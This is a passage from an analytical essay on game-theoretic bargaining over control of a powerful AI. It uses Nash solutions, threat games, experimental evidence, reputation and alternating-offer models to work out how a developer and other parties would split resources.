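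Nash's theory doesn't strictly cover this case, because it considers only problems in which both sides can gain. The developer can't gain anything, so the product of the gains is zero for every agreement it would accept. Nash's efficiency axiom doesn't help either, because it rules out an agreement only if another would be better for both sides. It therefore permits an agreement that leaves the others with 8 units and wastes the rest. A stronger version, which also rules out any agreement that could be improved for one side without making the other worse off, leads to 60 and 40.

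Both solutions apply again if the developer has even a little to gain from an agreement. If the developer would lose something it cares about by taking control alone, so that its disagreement payoff is 59, the Nash solution gives the others 40 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 40.03. But when the developer has almost nothing to gain, a slight dislike of the others or the trouble of negotiating could be enough to prevent an agreement. The others would have to offer something else the developer wants, such as safety or approval.

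### Unequal weights

The weighted Nash solution drops the symmetry axiom. It maximises

(*x* − 90)^*w* × (*y* − 8)^(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the developer's bargaining weight. With linear payoffs, maximising this product gives the developer exactly the fraction *w* of the surplus, and a weight of 0.5 gives the ordinary Nash solution. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out which rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry, and the weighted solutions are the result. The axioms leave the value of *w* open, so it has to come from somewhere else, such as the two sides' patience.

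Diminishing returns can produce the same split as a low bargaining weight. When the others started from nothing and valued units by their square root, the Nash solution gave them a third of what the conflict would have destroyed. They would get the same share with linear payoffs and a bargaining weight of one third. If one side gets less than half of a surplus, an analyst can't tell from the split alone whether that side is a weak negotiator or is easier to satisfy.

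### Ten parties instead of one

So far the others have bargained as one party. Suppose instead that they are ten separate parties, each with 0.8 units if there is no agreement, and that a deal requires the consent of all ten and the developer. The Nash solution for many parties maximises the product of all their gains. With linear payoffs, the eleven parties share the surplus of 2 units equally, so each gains 2/11, or about 0.18 units. The developer's share falls from 91 units to about 90.2, and the others' combined share rises from 9 to about 9.8.

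If the ten then merged into a single bargaining party, their combined share would fall back to 9 units, about 0.8 less than they would get by bargaining separately. Most people would expect the opposite from a union or an alliance. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi, who pointed it out in 1977. Chae and Heidhues found that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where there is no surplus unless everyone agrees, though it can in other situations.

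The others should not rely on this result, because it depends on how the analyst counts parties, and the formula doesn't specify how to count them. If the others were a million people with a veto each, the developer would gain about two millionths of a unit. The developer could also split into ten shareholders who each had to consent. There would then be ten parties on each side, and the developer's side would again get 91.

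Kalai shows that multiplying the parties is equivalent to changing the weights. Facing ten parties is the same as facing one party with a weight of 10/11. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that copying a party changes nothing if the copies share its original weight. If the ten split the original party's weight equally, the developer gets 91 units again. The figure of 90.2 is right only if bargaining weight multiplies when a group splits up.

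One explanation is that each separate party has its own "right to talk", and parties that merge give up all of these rights but one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, modelled this as the right to make a proposal. In a three-party example from earlier work, two parties can expect about 1.135 each if they bargain separately. If they merge and have only one party's chance of proposing, they get 1.125 each. If their chance is instead proportional to their number, they get about 1.167 each and the paradox disappears. The bargaining procedure determines which version is closer to real talks, and a developer would presumably try to get the procedure that suits it.

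The assumption that every party has a veto is even less realistic. The developer might do without one of the ten or make separate deals with the ones it needs. Interchangeable suppliers would also lose their leverage by splitting up, because they would undercut one another. Ray and Vohra (2025) observe that economists still have no widely applicable account of how a group divides a surplus when some of its members could make a deal among themselves. Until there is one, the two-party result of 91 and 9 is a safer starting point than 90.2.

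### How people respond to disagreement payoffs in experiments

These calculations assume that the parties take full account of what they would get without an agreement, but people in experiments often don't. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had pairs of people divide a sum of money. Both knew the two disagreement payoffs, which varied at random between 5% and 45% of the total. Under the Nash solution, a bargainer should get 50p more for each £1 rise in their own disagreement payoff and 50p less for each £1 rise in their opponent's. The actual effects were about half as large.

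Neither person's disagreement payoff exceeded 45% of the total, so an equal split was always better for both than no deal. The developer, by contrast, would get 40 units less from an equal split than from no deal. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, tested what happens when one side can get more than half of the total alone.

In the experiment, 176 people, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, bargained in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, everyone spent five minutes translating strings of letters into numbers, and each completed string added 15p to that person's disagreement payoff. One member of each pair got shorter strings, so the disagreement payoffs were usually unequal. Participants didn't know the strings differed in length and may have felt they had earned their positions. In 105 of the 440 pairs, one person's disagreement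 payoff was more than £5.

Some pairs played a demand game, in which each person named an amount once, without knowing the other's. If the two amounts totaled more than £10, both got their disagreement payoffs. The other pairs had about two minutes to exchange offers freely. The table gives the results for pairs that reached an agreement. The response is the sum of the effects of a person's own disagreement payoff and the opponent's, and the Nash solution predicts that it equals 1.

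| Format and disagreement payoffs | Response | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game, neither above half | 0.25 | 54% |
| Demand game, one above half | 0.72 | 5% |
| Free bargaining, neither above half | 0.68 | 42% |
| Free bargaining, one above half | 0.87 | 8% |

When neither person could get more than half alone, about half of all agreements were equal splits of the £10. When one person could, equal splits nearly disappeared and people responded much more strongly to their positions. In free bargaining, the 95% confidence interval for the response was 0.72 to 1.02, which is consistent with the full effect that theory predicts. The evidence that people respond more strongly when one side can get more than half alone is weaker if pairs that failed to agree are included.

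Anbarci and Feltovich think that people are drawn to an equal split because it is an obvious place to settle, but that they stop being drawn to it when it would cost one of them money. An equal split would leave the developer, with 90 of the 100 units, worse off, so the theory should predict its bargain better than it predicts bargains between more equal parties.

However, in a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, many pairs split the money equally even though one person could get roughly 80% of the total without a deal, so some people gave up well over a third of what they could have taken alone. In one version, the disagreement payoffs were about 81% and 8%, close to those in the running example. The bound of 90 to 92 units would fail in the same way if the developer cared about treating the others fairly, because units would no longer measure everything it wanted.

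Those participants met face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement, whereas in Aberdeen everyone bargained anonymously by computer. Anbarci and Feltovich suspect that this explains much of the difference. Leaders who negotiate over an AI would know each other, which makes their talks more like the 1982 experiment. But they would answer to a board, an army or a party and would be giving up far more than a few pounds, so it would be risky for parties that could not deploy the AI alone to count on the generosity that students showed each other.

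How the parties describe the bargain might also matter. Anbarci and Feltovich expect that if people received their disagreement payoffs at the start and bargained only over what was left, most would split the remainder equally. In theory, this is the same as bargaining over the whole amount with those payoffs as the fallback. So the developer has a reason to describe the talks as being about the remaining 2 units, while the others have a reason to describe them as being about all 100.

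## Calculating the split when each side chooses a threat

The calculations so far kept the disagreement point at (90, 8). But each side may be able to choose what it will do if the talks fail, and to announce its choice beforehand in the hope of a better deal. Suppose that a developer deploying the AI alone could either avoid interfering with the others or exclude them from most of what they would otherwise keep. The others could acquiesce, or obstruct the developer by withholding things it needs. The table shows what each side would have in each case, with the developer's units first.

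| | Others acquiesce | Others obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Developer leaves them alone | (90, 8) | (60, 3) |
| Developer excludes them | (88, 1) | (58, 0) |

The developer always loses 2 units by excluding the others, perhaps because it has to guard what it takes. If the others obstruct, the developer loses 30 units and they lose 5, or only 1 if the developer excludes them anyway. Once the talks had failed, a side that could still choose freely would avoid its own loss by not excluding or obstructing, so the result would be (90, 8). To make a threat, a side has to commit itself to taking that loss.

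### Threats, demands and the division

Nash analysed this situation in 1953 as a game with a fixed order of moves. Each side chooses a threat without knowing the other's, and commits to carrying it out if they reach no agreement. The two sides then learn each other's threats, and each names the payoff it demands. If the resources can cover both demands, each side gets what it asked for. If not, both carry out their threats.

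The demands alone don't settle the division, because more than one pair can be stable. If the disagreement point is (90, 8), demands of 91 and 9 are stable, since a side that asked for more would wreck the agreement and a side that asked for less would get less. Demands of 90.2 and 9.8 are stable for the same reason. Nash resolved this by assuming that the two sides are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Asking for a little more then slightly raises the risk of failure, which matters most to the side with more to gain from the agreement. With linear payoffs, the only stable demands are those that give both sides the same gain. Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* that as the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, only the Nash solution remains.

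The threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then determines the split. In a 1950 version of the paper, Nash derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In both cases, each side chooses its threat based on the agreement it will lead to. If the two sides agree, neither carries out its threat.

### A rule for the split

Suppose the threats would leave the developer with *D* units and the others with *O*. As before, an even split of the surplus gives the developer 50 + (*D* − *O*)/2 units and the others 50 − (*D* − *O*)/2. Only the difference between *D* and *O* moves the split away from half each. The amount the threats would waste has no effect, so a disagreement point of (60, 3) leads to the same split as (57, 0).

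The developer therefore wants *D* − *O* to be as large as possible, and the others want it to be as small as possible. This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, even though both sides would like to avoid waste. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, this game has a value, δ. The developer can make the difference at least δ whatever the others do, and the others can keep it from exceeding δ. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives the general rule for the split. If the most that the two sides can produce together is *s*, the developer gets *s*/2 + δ/2 and the others get *s*/2 − δ/2.

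The rule requires transferable payoffs, meaning that one side can give the other units that both value equally. Under the rule, a side gains from making a threat if carrying it out would reduce the other side's payoff by more than its own, and the gain is half the difference.

Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses between two actions. If she takes the first, she gets 1 and her opponent gets 5, or she gets 2 and he gets 4, depending on what he does. If she takes the second, both get nothing. She would never choose the second action without a reason to threaten, so the predicted payoffs without commitments are 1 and 5. But if she can commit to it as a threat, the difference between their payoffs under the threat is zero, so they split the total of 6 evenly. If he could respond to the threatened action by reducing her payoff by 1, she would get only 2.5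 and he would get 3.5.

Economists also call the result the cooperative–competitive value, or coco value. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) splits any two-party game into a team game, in which both parties get the average of their two payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A party's coco value is its best payoff in the team game plus its value in the zero-sum game. In one example, a hot-dog vendor earns $3 per customer and a second vendor earns $1. If both go to the beach, they earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor goes to the airport instead, they earn $600 and $80. The best team result is $340 each, and the zero-sum game is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second, so they should end up with $440 and $240. The second vendor therefore goes to the airport, and the first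 pays them $160.

Other theorists had proposed different procedures for games with threats, some meant for arbitrators. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, showed that with transferable payoffs all the major ones give this same value. So, as with a fixed disagreement point, an analyst who accepts linear payoffs has little need to choose among rules. The more doubtful assumptions are that both sides can make binding commitments and that both are risk-neutral.

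### The split in the running example

The next table shows the developer's units minus the others' for each pair of threats.

| | Others acquiesce | Others obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Developer leaves them alone | 82 | 57 |
| Developer excludes them | 87 | 58 |

Exclusion makes the difference larger whatever the others do, and obstruction makes it smaller whatever the developer does. The developer therefore threatens exclusion, the others threaten obstruction, and the value of the game is 58. The developer gets 50 + 58/2 = 79 units and the others get 21.

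The result is very different if one side can't commit to its threat and would instead do whatever was best for itself if the talks failed.

| Who can make binding threats | Disagreement point | Developer gets | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (90, 8) | 91 | 9 |
| Only the developer | (88, 1) | 93.5 | 6.5 |
| Only the others | (60, 3) | 78.5 | 21.5 |
| Both | (58, 0) | 79 | 21 |

If the developer excluded the others, they would lose 7 units and the developer would lose 2, so threatening to do this gains the developer half the difference, or 2.5 units. If the others obstructed, the developer would lose 30 units and they would lose 5, so threatening to do this gains them 12.5. If both sides make threats, the developer still gains from its own, but only half a unit, because the others would have just 3 units left to lose.

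A developer near total control has little to gain from threats, because the others have so little left to take. Even if it could take all 8 of their units without losing any of its own, the threat would raise its share by only 4. The others have much more to target, since the developer holds 90 units. The developer still gets more than half under any combination of these threats, because it has more units than the others in every cell of the table.

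The developer's threats become much more powerful if it can push the others below zero, to an outcome they consider worse than having no resources, for example through violence or persecution. Suppose the others can't obstruct, and the developer threatens an outcome that would leave it with 88 units and the others at −12. The difference is 100, so the developer gets everything. If the others can obstruct, so that the developer would have only 58 units, it would have to threaten to push them down to −42 to get the same result. The formula stops working if the difference exceeds 100, because the others have nothing more to hand over.

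How much the others gain from threatening obstruction depends on how much the developer needs them. If a developer that leaves them alone would lose only 6 units from obstruction instead of 30, and the others would still lose 5, the threat would gain the others half a unit. Mohseni expects the share of output that others can destroy to fall as AI becomes more capable, so the 79–21 split may be available only for a while.

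The split should also depend on how much a threat would hurt the side that makes it, but Lloyd Shapley's original method gets this wrong. It starts from the most each side can guarantee itself, which is 60 units for the developer and 1 for the others, and gives them 79.5 and 20.5. Suppose obstruction would leave the others 10 units worse off than before, perhaps because people would die. Under Nash's rule, their share falls from 21 to 16. Under Shapley's method, it stays at 20.5, because what each side can guarantee itself has not changed. Kohlberg and Neyman trace the error to letting a side protect itself with one action and hurt its opponent with another, when it can take only one.

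### Whether the others would carry out the threat

The others' 21 units depend on a threat to obstruct, which would hurt them if they carried it out. If the talks failed and the developer then left them alone, obstructing would leave them with 3 units instead of 8. A developer that doubts they would obstruct has no reason to offer them 21.

Nash assumed that each side would be bound to carry out its threat if bargaining failed. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi describes cooperative games as those in which players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. But players could have enforceable agreements without being able to make irrevocable threats. A court might enforce a contract to share an AI's output, for example, but would be unlikely to enforce a promise to cut off the developer's electricity out of spite.

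A threat to obstruct can help the others even if it is only partly credible. Suppose the developer threatens exclusion, and both sides believe that the others would obstruct with probability *q*. The expected difference is then 87 − 29*q*, so the developer gets 93.5 − 14.5*q* units. At even odds, the others get 13.75 units, compared with 9 if nobody made threats.

The others would certainly want to commit themselves if they could. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, let each player decide whether to be bound by a threat, and with two players the result was essentially the same as Nash's. The others may lack a way to commit themselves, though. They could pass a law that automatically stops supplies when a developer deploys without an agreement, or give the decision to an agency with no authority to relent. But a legislature can repeal a law, and the others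 are many parties, each of which would prefer someone else to bear the losses from obstruction. The developer is a single organisation and may be able to give the AI itself instructions that are hard to reverse. If so, the case to worry about is the one in which only the developer can commit itself, where the split is 93.5 and 6.5.

However, the developer's own threat reduces what the others lose by obstructing. They would lose 5 units by obstructing a developer that left them alone, but only 1 by obstructing one that excluded them. Suppose they can't commit themselves, but are angry enough to obstruct if they lose no more than 2 units by it. A developer that threatened to exclude them would face obstruction and get 79 units. If it promised to leave them alone and they believed the promise, it would get 91, so it should look for a way to rule out exclusion rather than threaten it.

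Some writers object to using threats in the calculation at all. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between humans, who often can't commit to actions against their own interests, and adds that rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. He also notes that threats can leave a party with less than it would have got without bargaining. Here, the developer gets 79 units from the agreement but would have had 90 if both sides had done what was best for them without one. A developer that expected this might refuse to negotiate, or might try to deploy before the others had committed to their threats. If it could reliably ignore threats, the split would return to 91 and 9, and some proposed division rules are meant to resist threats in this way.

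The commitments might also be weak because each side is unsure whether it will be bound by them when the time comes. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, studies attempts to commit to a proposal before talks begin. As both sides' power to commit fades, all equilibrium outcomes approach a Nash solution with bargaining weights. The paper covers commitments to demands, not to doing harm, but its result suggests that the ordinary calculation can still be useful when commitments are weak.

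### Reputation instead of binding threats

The best defence of Nash's result drops the assumption that threats are binding. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, two parties bargain for as long as they like, and meanwhile each keeps choosing actions that affect them both. Either side can accept the other's current offer at any time, which makes it an enforceable contract. Each side carries out its threat from the start of the talks until they settle, instead of waiting for the talks to fail.

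Each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it will never change its demand or its behaviour. A flexible party can pretend to be stubborn. The talks then become a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

Suppose the others demand 21 units and obstruct in the meantime, while the developer demands 91 and leaves them alone. During the standoff, the developer receives payoffs at a rate of 60 and the others at a rate of 3. The developer could have 79 by giving in, so it loses 19 by waiting, and it would gain 12 if the others gave in instead. The others could have 9 by giving in, so they lose 6 by waiting, and they would also gain 12 if the developer gave in. In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate that makes the other just willing to wait. This rate is 19/12 of the interest rate for the others and 6/12 of it for the developer.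 If the interest rate is 10% a year, the others give in at about 16% a year and the developer at 5%.

The side expected to give in faster has the advantage. Each month the others hold out makes them look more stubborn, and because people expected them to give in fairly soon, their reputation for stubbornness grows quickly. The developer's grows slowly. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain that the other is stubborn at the same moment, because a flexible side has no reason to hold out against an opponent who will never give in. The developer's reputation can catch up only if a flexible developer is very likely to give in at once, so that one that doesn't is much more likely to be stubborn. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn once both have stated their positions, the developer gives in immediately about 96% of the time. At 0.1%, it does so about 99% of the time.

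Abreu and Pearce prove that this holds generally. As the chance of stubbornness falls towards zero on both sides, each party's payoff approaches what it would get in Nash's threat game, which in the running example is 79 and 21. Without the possibility of stubbornness, almost any division could be an equilibrium. A party can secure almost its full Nash payoff by demanding its Nash share and carrying out its Nash threat until the other side accepts. The proof requires that each side's stubborn types include one that behaves this way, and that neither side is vastly more likely to be stubborn than the other. The payoff result also holds when stubborn parties can follow complicated strategies that respond to the other side's actions.

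In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop Nash's suggestion for choosing among the equilibria of his original two-stage game. They then apply similar reasoning to a game with no fixed end, where they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem. Their analysis extends to games in which the situation changes over time.

These results answer the objection that obstruction leaves the others 5 units worse off. They accept this loss during the talks because it helps them get a better settlement soon, not because a past promise forces them to. But this answer applies only to threats that a party can apply and then lift, such as withholding chips or electricity, and not to an irreversible deployment. The calculation also changes if the developer gets its payoff only by ending the talks. The 2007 model also assumes that the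 parties are equally patient and that a signed contract holds.

In practice, the others would also have to survive the standoff. Three units may be too little to feed a population, and a government whose voters are going hungry will find it hard to convince the other side that it would hold out.

### When commitments clash

In the Abreu and Pearce model, failure to agree is rare because real stubbornness is rare. This may not hold for parties that can make strong commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) starts from the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. The model is a qualitative sketch, not a theorem, and covers many kinds of disputes, including diplomacy between national AI projects.

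This model of bargaining has two phases. Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to constraints on how it will bargain, learn about the other's commitments or prepare in other ways. Once each knows exactly which procedure the other has committed to, they exchange demands and state what they will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each takes its outside option, which may mean conflict.

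Suppose the developer expects the others to back down, so it commits to demanding 93.5 units and excluding the others if it doesn't get that much. Meanwhile, the others commit to demanding 21 units and obstructing if they don't get them. Each demand is sensible under one assumption about who can commit, but together they come to 114.5 units, more than the 100 available. The developer ends up with 58 units and the others with none. This wastes 42 units, compared with 2 if the developer had deployed alone and neither side had made threats.

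In Nash's game this doesn't happen, because the parties choose their demands after seeing each other's threats, and they coordinate on an equilibrium. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that they will coordinate. The agents may commit at different times and with poor guesses about each other. An agent may even refuse to find out what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first, which is dangerous if both agents do it.

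Even so, gambling on threats can be attractive to the weaker side. A successful threat brings the others 21 units, compared with a certain 9 if they don't threaten, so they gain on average as long as the chance of ending at (58, 0) is below about 57%. If that chance is 50%, they expect 10.5 units and the developer expects 68.5, which means the two sides together lose 21 units on average. People who dislike risk would make threats only if the chance of failure were well below 57%, but a group that expects very little from a peaceful settlement has little reason to be careful.

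In DiGiovanni's model, commitments can be conditional. For example, an agent can commit to making a high demand only if it can prove that the other agent would accept. Agents could also attach a renegotiation procedure to their commitments, to be used if their demands clash. The model leaves out private information and commitments that are only partly credible, both of which would be common in talks between states. DiGiovanni doubts that including them would change which remedies look most promising.

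### Coercion before the AI is deployed

The others may have much more power before deployment than after it. A state that learns a rival is close to deploying a very powerful AI can accept this, try to negotiate or threaten to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers will not simply accept it. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

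Under the threat rule, such a proposal affects the division as well as deterrence. Suppose that successful sabotage would leave the developer with 30 units and the rival state with 10, after retaliation. The difference is only 20, so a rival certain of success could bargain for 40 of the 100 units. If sabotage works only half the time, and the developer responds to a failed attempt by deploying the AI and excluding the rival, the expected disagreement point is (59, 5.5), and the rival gets 23.25 units. With a one-in-ten chance of success, it gets 9.85, hardly more than it would without any threat. The developer therefore has a reason to make its project harder to sabotage even if it hopes for an agreement, and the rival has a reason to settle before that happens.

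Sabotage may also need less commitment than obstruction after deployment. A rival that expects to be left with 1 unit would rather gamble on sabotage, which is worth 5.5 units to it, even if it hasn't committed to doing so, but it would not take that gamble if it expected to keep 8 units by doing nothing. A developer that can credibly promise to leave the rival alone unless attacked therefore removes the reason for sabotage, and an even split of the surplus again gives the developer 91 units. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, the developer gets 76.75. In this example, being believed is worth 14.25 units to the developer, several times what it could gain from any threat in the original table.

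These figures assume that both sides agree on the odds and that nobody acts before the talks are over. States often misjudge how far along a rival's programme is. A rival that thinks deployment is weeks away has no time for long negotiations, and retaliation might exceed what either side planned for. The record of coercion against weapons programmes is also mixed. Sabotage set back Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement, but neither ended the programme, and the United States left the agreement three years later. If coercion only delays an AI project, the calculation should use the value of the delay, not the value of stopping the project for good.

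### Threats among more than two parties

If we treat the others as one party, we can't see which of them can obstruct. In 1963 Harsanyi extended Nash's threat game to any number of parties, but his procedure was complicated. Kohlberg and Neyman found a much simpler formula for the same solution. For each group of parties, they calculate its threat power, which is the largest amount by which the group can ensure that its total payoff exceeds everyone else's, if each camp acts as one. To find a party's value, they average the threat power of the groups that include it, first within each group size and then across the sizes. With two parties, this gives Nash's rule.

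The formula follows from five axioms. Four are versions of standard ones: the parties waste nothing, interchangeable parties get the same value, a party that affects nobody and receives nothing has a value of zero, and the value of two unrelated games played together is the sum of their values. The new axiom, on balanced threats, is that every party's value is zero if no group has any threat power and the parties together can't produce anything. Kohlberg and Neyman had already shown in *Games of Threats* (2018) that similar axioms lead to the same kind of average when the threat powers are given directly.

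Suppose the others are two equal parties, each with 4 units if nobody makes threats. The developer loses 1 unit by excluding one of them, and an agreement with just one of them saves 1 of the 2 wasted units. The other effects in the original table divide equally between the two. The result depends on what each could do to the developer without the other.

| Damage from obstruction | Power of the developer alone | Power of the developer with one party | Developer gets | Each other party gets |
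|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party does half | 58 | 79 | 79 | 10.5 |
| Either party can do all of it | 57.5 | 64 | 73.8 | 13.1 |
| No damage unless both obstruct | 58 | 93.5 | 83.8 | 8.1 |

In each row, the developer's payoff is the average of the two threat powers and 100, the threat power of all three parties together. If each of the other two parties can do half of the damage, bargaining jointly or separately makes no difference. If either can do all of it, they get about 26 units by staying separate, because the developer then has to satisfy each of them, and only about 21 by merging. If they can do damage only together, they get about 16 units separately and would gain about 5 by merging. This formula favours splitting up only when each part can do serious damage by itself, whereas the Nash solution for many parties always favours it.

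Kohlberg and Neyman get a similar pattern for officials who can block economic activity. One regulator who must approve or reject a large number of equally valuable projects together can extract about a quarter of their total value. If two regulators must both approve, they get about 42% between them, but only about 8% if approval from either is enough. A developer that needs permission from several governments is in a similar position to firms that need both regulators' approval. If it can move its data centres to any willing country, its position is much closer to that of firms that need only one.

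Models of the bargaining process give this solution some support. *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010) describes a procedure for any number of players, inspired by Nash's, in which commitment to threats is central, and connects it to the Shapley value when payoffs are transferable. But Mao's finding that players choose to commit themselves doesn't fully extend to three players. In two of his three versions of the game, there is a three-player example in which not everyone commits. A small state may prefer to let a larger one make the threat and take the blame for it.

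A more basic doubt is whether a group's threats should change the starting point of the bargain at all. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) measure gains only from what each individual would have without an agreement. What a group could get on its own matters only if the agreement would otherwise give the group less than that. In the three-party example, with individual disagreement payoffs of 90, 4 and 4, equal gains give the developer about 90.7 units and the others about 4.7 each. The developer and one other party could get 95 units together without the third, but the agreement already gives them about 95.3, so this option doesn't change the split. Joint obstruction by the two other parties doesn't change it either, because it would not increase what they could get for themselves. The developer's share in this example can therefore range from about 74 to 91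 units, depending on how the others can obstruct the developer and on whether a threat to do harm counts.

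## Treating lone deployment as a way to leave the talks

Suppose a developer says it will deploy the AI alone unless it gets 93 units. If neither side can commit to a threat, the others can ignore this one, because the developer would rather settle for 91 than deploy and get 90. Economists often analyse bargaining without commitments using Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game, in which two sides take turns making offers. An analyst using this game has to work out what each side receives while the talks continue and what it can get only by ending them. Nash's formula takes only one disagreement payoff for each side, and the payoff from lone deployment may be the wrong one to use.

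### Alternating offers

Suppose at first that the AI stays idle until the two sides agree, and that neither can leave the talks. The developer proposes how to divide the 100 units. The others can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make their own proposal one round later. The developer can then accept or refuse, and the two sides can keep alternating proposals with no limit on the number of rounds. They have a reason to settle because each values a unit less the later it arrives. A side's discount factor, δ, is the value now of a unit that arrives one round later. With a factor of 0.9, 50 units next round are worth 45 now.

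Let *x* be the fraction the developer gets when it makes the offer, and *y* the fraction the others get when they make it. The developer's discount factor is δ₁ and the others' is δ₂. If the others refuse the developer's offer, they will get *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* to them today. The developer offers them exactly that and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

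*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both factors are 0.9 and the developer makes the first offer, it gets about 52.6 units and the others get 47.4. The two sides agree at once, since waiting would only reduce the value of what they divide.

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys games of this kind and presents a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no other outcome is possible if neither side believes empty threats. Suppose there were several equilibria, and let *m* be the smallest fraction the developer gets in any of them when it makes the first offer. When the others make an offer, they can't get more than 1 − δ₁*m*, because the developer could refuse and get at least *m* a round later. They will therefore accept anything above δ₂(1 − δ₁*m*) from the developer now. So *m* is at least 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁*m*), which means *m* is at least *x*. A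 matching argument shows that no equilibrium gives the developer more than *x*, so every equilibrium gives it exactly *x*.

Going first matters less when the sides can respond quickly. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the developer's fraction approaches *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the developer's discount rate per year and *r*₂ is the others'. Suppose these rates are 5% and 10%. With one offer a year, the developer gets 68.3 units if it goes first and 65.0 if it goes second. With weekly offers, it gets about 66.7 units, and going first rather than second adds less than 0.1 units.

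The more patient side gets a larger share because it loses a smaller percentage of that share to delay. At a split of 66.7 and 33.3, each side loses about 3.3 units for a year's delay, which is 5% of the developer's share and 10% of the others' share. If the others held out for 40 units, they would lose 4 units a year and the developer only 3, so they would be under more pressure to settle. The developer's bargaining weight in this example is two thirds, which comes entirely from the two discount rates. A government facing an election might have a high rate, and so might a developer that fears a rival will deploy first.

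The result is much more extreme if each side loses a fixed amount per round of delay instead of a percentage. The side that loses less per round then gets everything if it makes the first offer. If the other side makes the first offer, it gets only the amount its opponent would lose in one round. A tiny difference in these losses can therefore decide the whole division. If the losses are equal, many divisions are possible, and some are reached only after a delay.

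The prediction also requires that there are only two parties and that they can divide the resources finely. If they could divide the 100 units only in whole numbers, and both had discount factors above 0.99, any division could be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this is rarely a problem in practice, but control over an AI might come in a few large pieces, such as board seats or vetoes. If three parties must all agree and share a discount factor of at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium. The calculation for the developer and the others therefore assumes that the others can act as one party.

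### Adding an exit option

With equal patience and rapid offers, the developer and the others get 50 units each. Suppose that after refusing an offer, the developer can end the talks and deploy the AI alone. Lone deployment is then an exit option, which gives the developer 90 units only if it leaves. The others must offer it at least 90 to keep it in the talks, so the split becomes 90 and 10. The developer gets none of the surplus from agreement, because 90 is what it would get by deploying alone.

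The developer can't get 91 by threatening to leave. If it demanded 91, the others could refuse and offer 90 in the next round. The developer would then have no reason to leave, because leaving would also bring it 90. It can get slightly more than 90 only if it makes the first offer, because the others would have to wait a round to get their 10 units. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra is at most 0.1 units.

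An exit option worth less than 50 units would change nothing. A developer that could get 30 units alone would rather keep bargaining for 50, and the other side knows this. In general, an exit option matters only if it is worth more than the side would get by continuing to bargain. If only one side has such an option, it gets the value of its exit and the other side gets the rest. If both sides do, there is no agreement.

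The table compares this with an even split of the surplus when lone deployment is the disagreement point. It lists the developer's units first, and the others get 8 units from lone deployment in every row.

| Developer's payoff from lone deployment | Split if it is an exit option | Split if it is the disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50–50 | 61–39 |
| 50 | 50–50 | 71–29 |
| 70 | 70–30 | 81–19 |
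| 90 | 90–10 | 91–9 |

In the running example, the distinction makes a difference of only 1 unit because so little surplus is left. The difference would be 21 units if the developer could get half of everything alone. The distinction therefore matters most when lone deployment looks feasible but likely to lose much of the value, as it might for a developer that still depends on outside suppliers.

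Treating lone deployment as an exit option also changes what each side should try to improve. If lone deployment is worth more than 50 units to the developer, each unit taken off that payoff gains the others a whole unit, instead of the half unit they would gain under Nash's rule. If the others could credibly threaten to obstruct the developer after lone deployment, leaving it with 60 units, they would get 40 under an agreement, compared with 21.5 under Nash's rule. Increasing what they would keep after lone deployment gains them nothing if the amount stays below the 10 units they already get from an agreement.

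Patience also stops mattering, unless the others' discount rate is more than nine times the developer's, in which case patience brings the developer more than its exit does. For example, a developer with a discount rate of 5%, facing others with a rate of 10%, would get 66.7 units without an exit and 90 with one. It would also get 90 with an exit if both sides were equally patient.

### Which payoffs belong in Nash's formula

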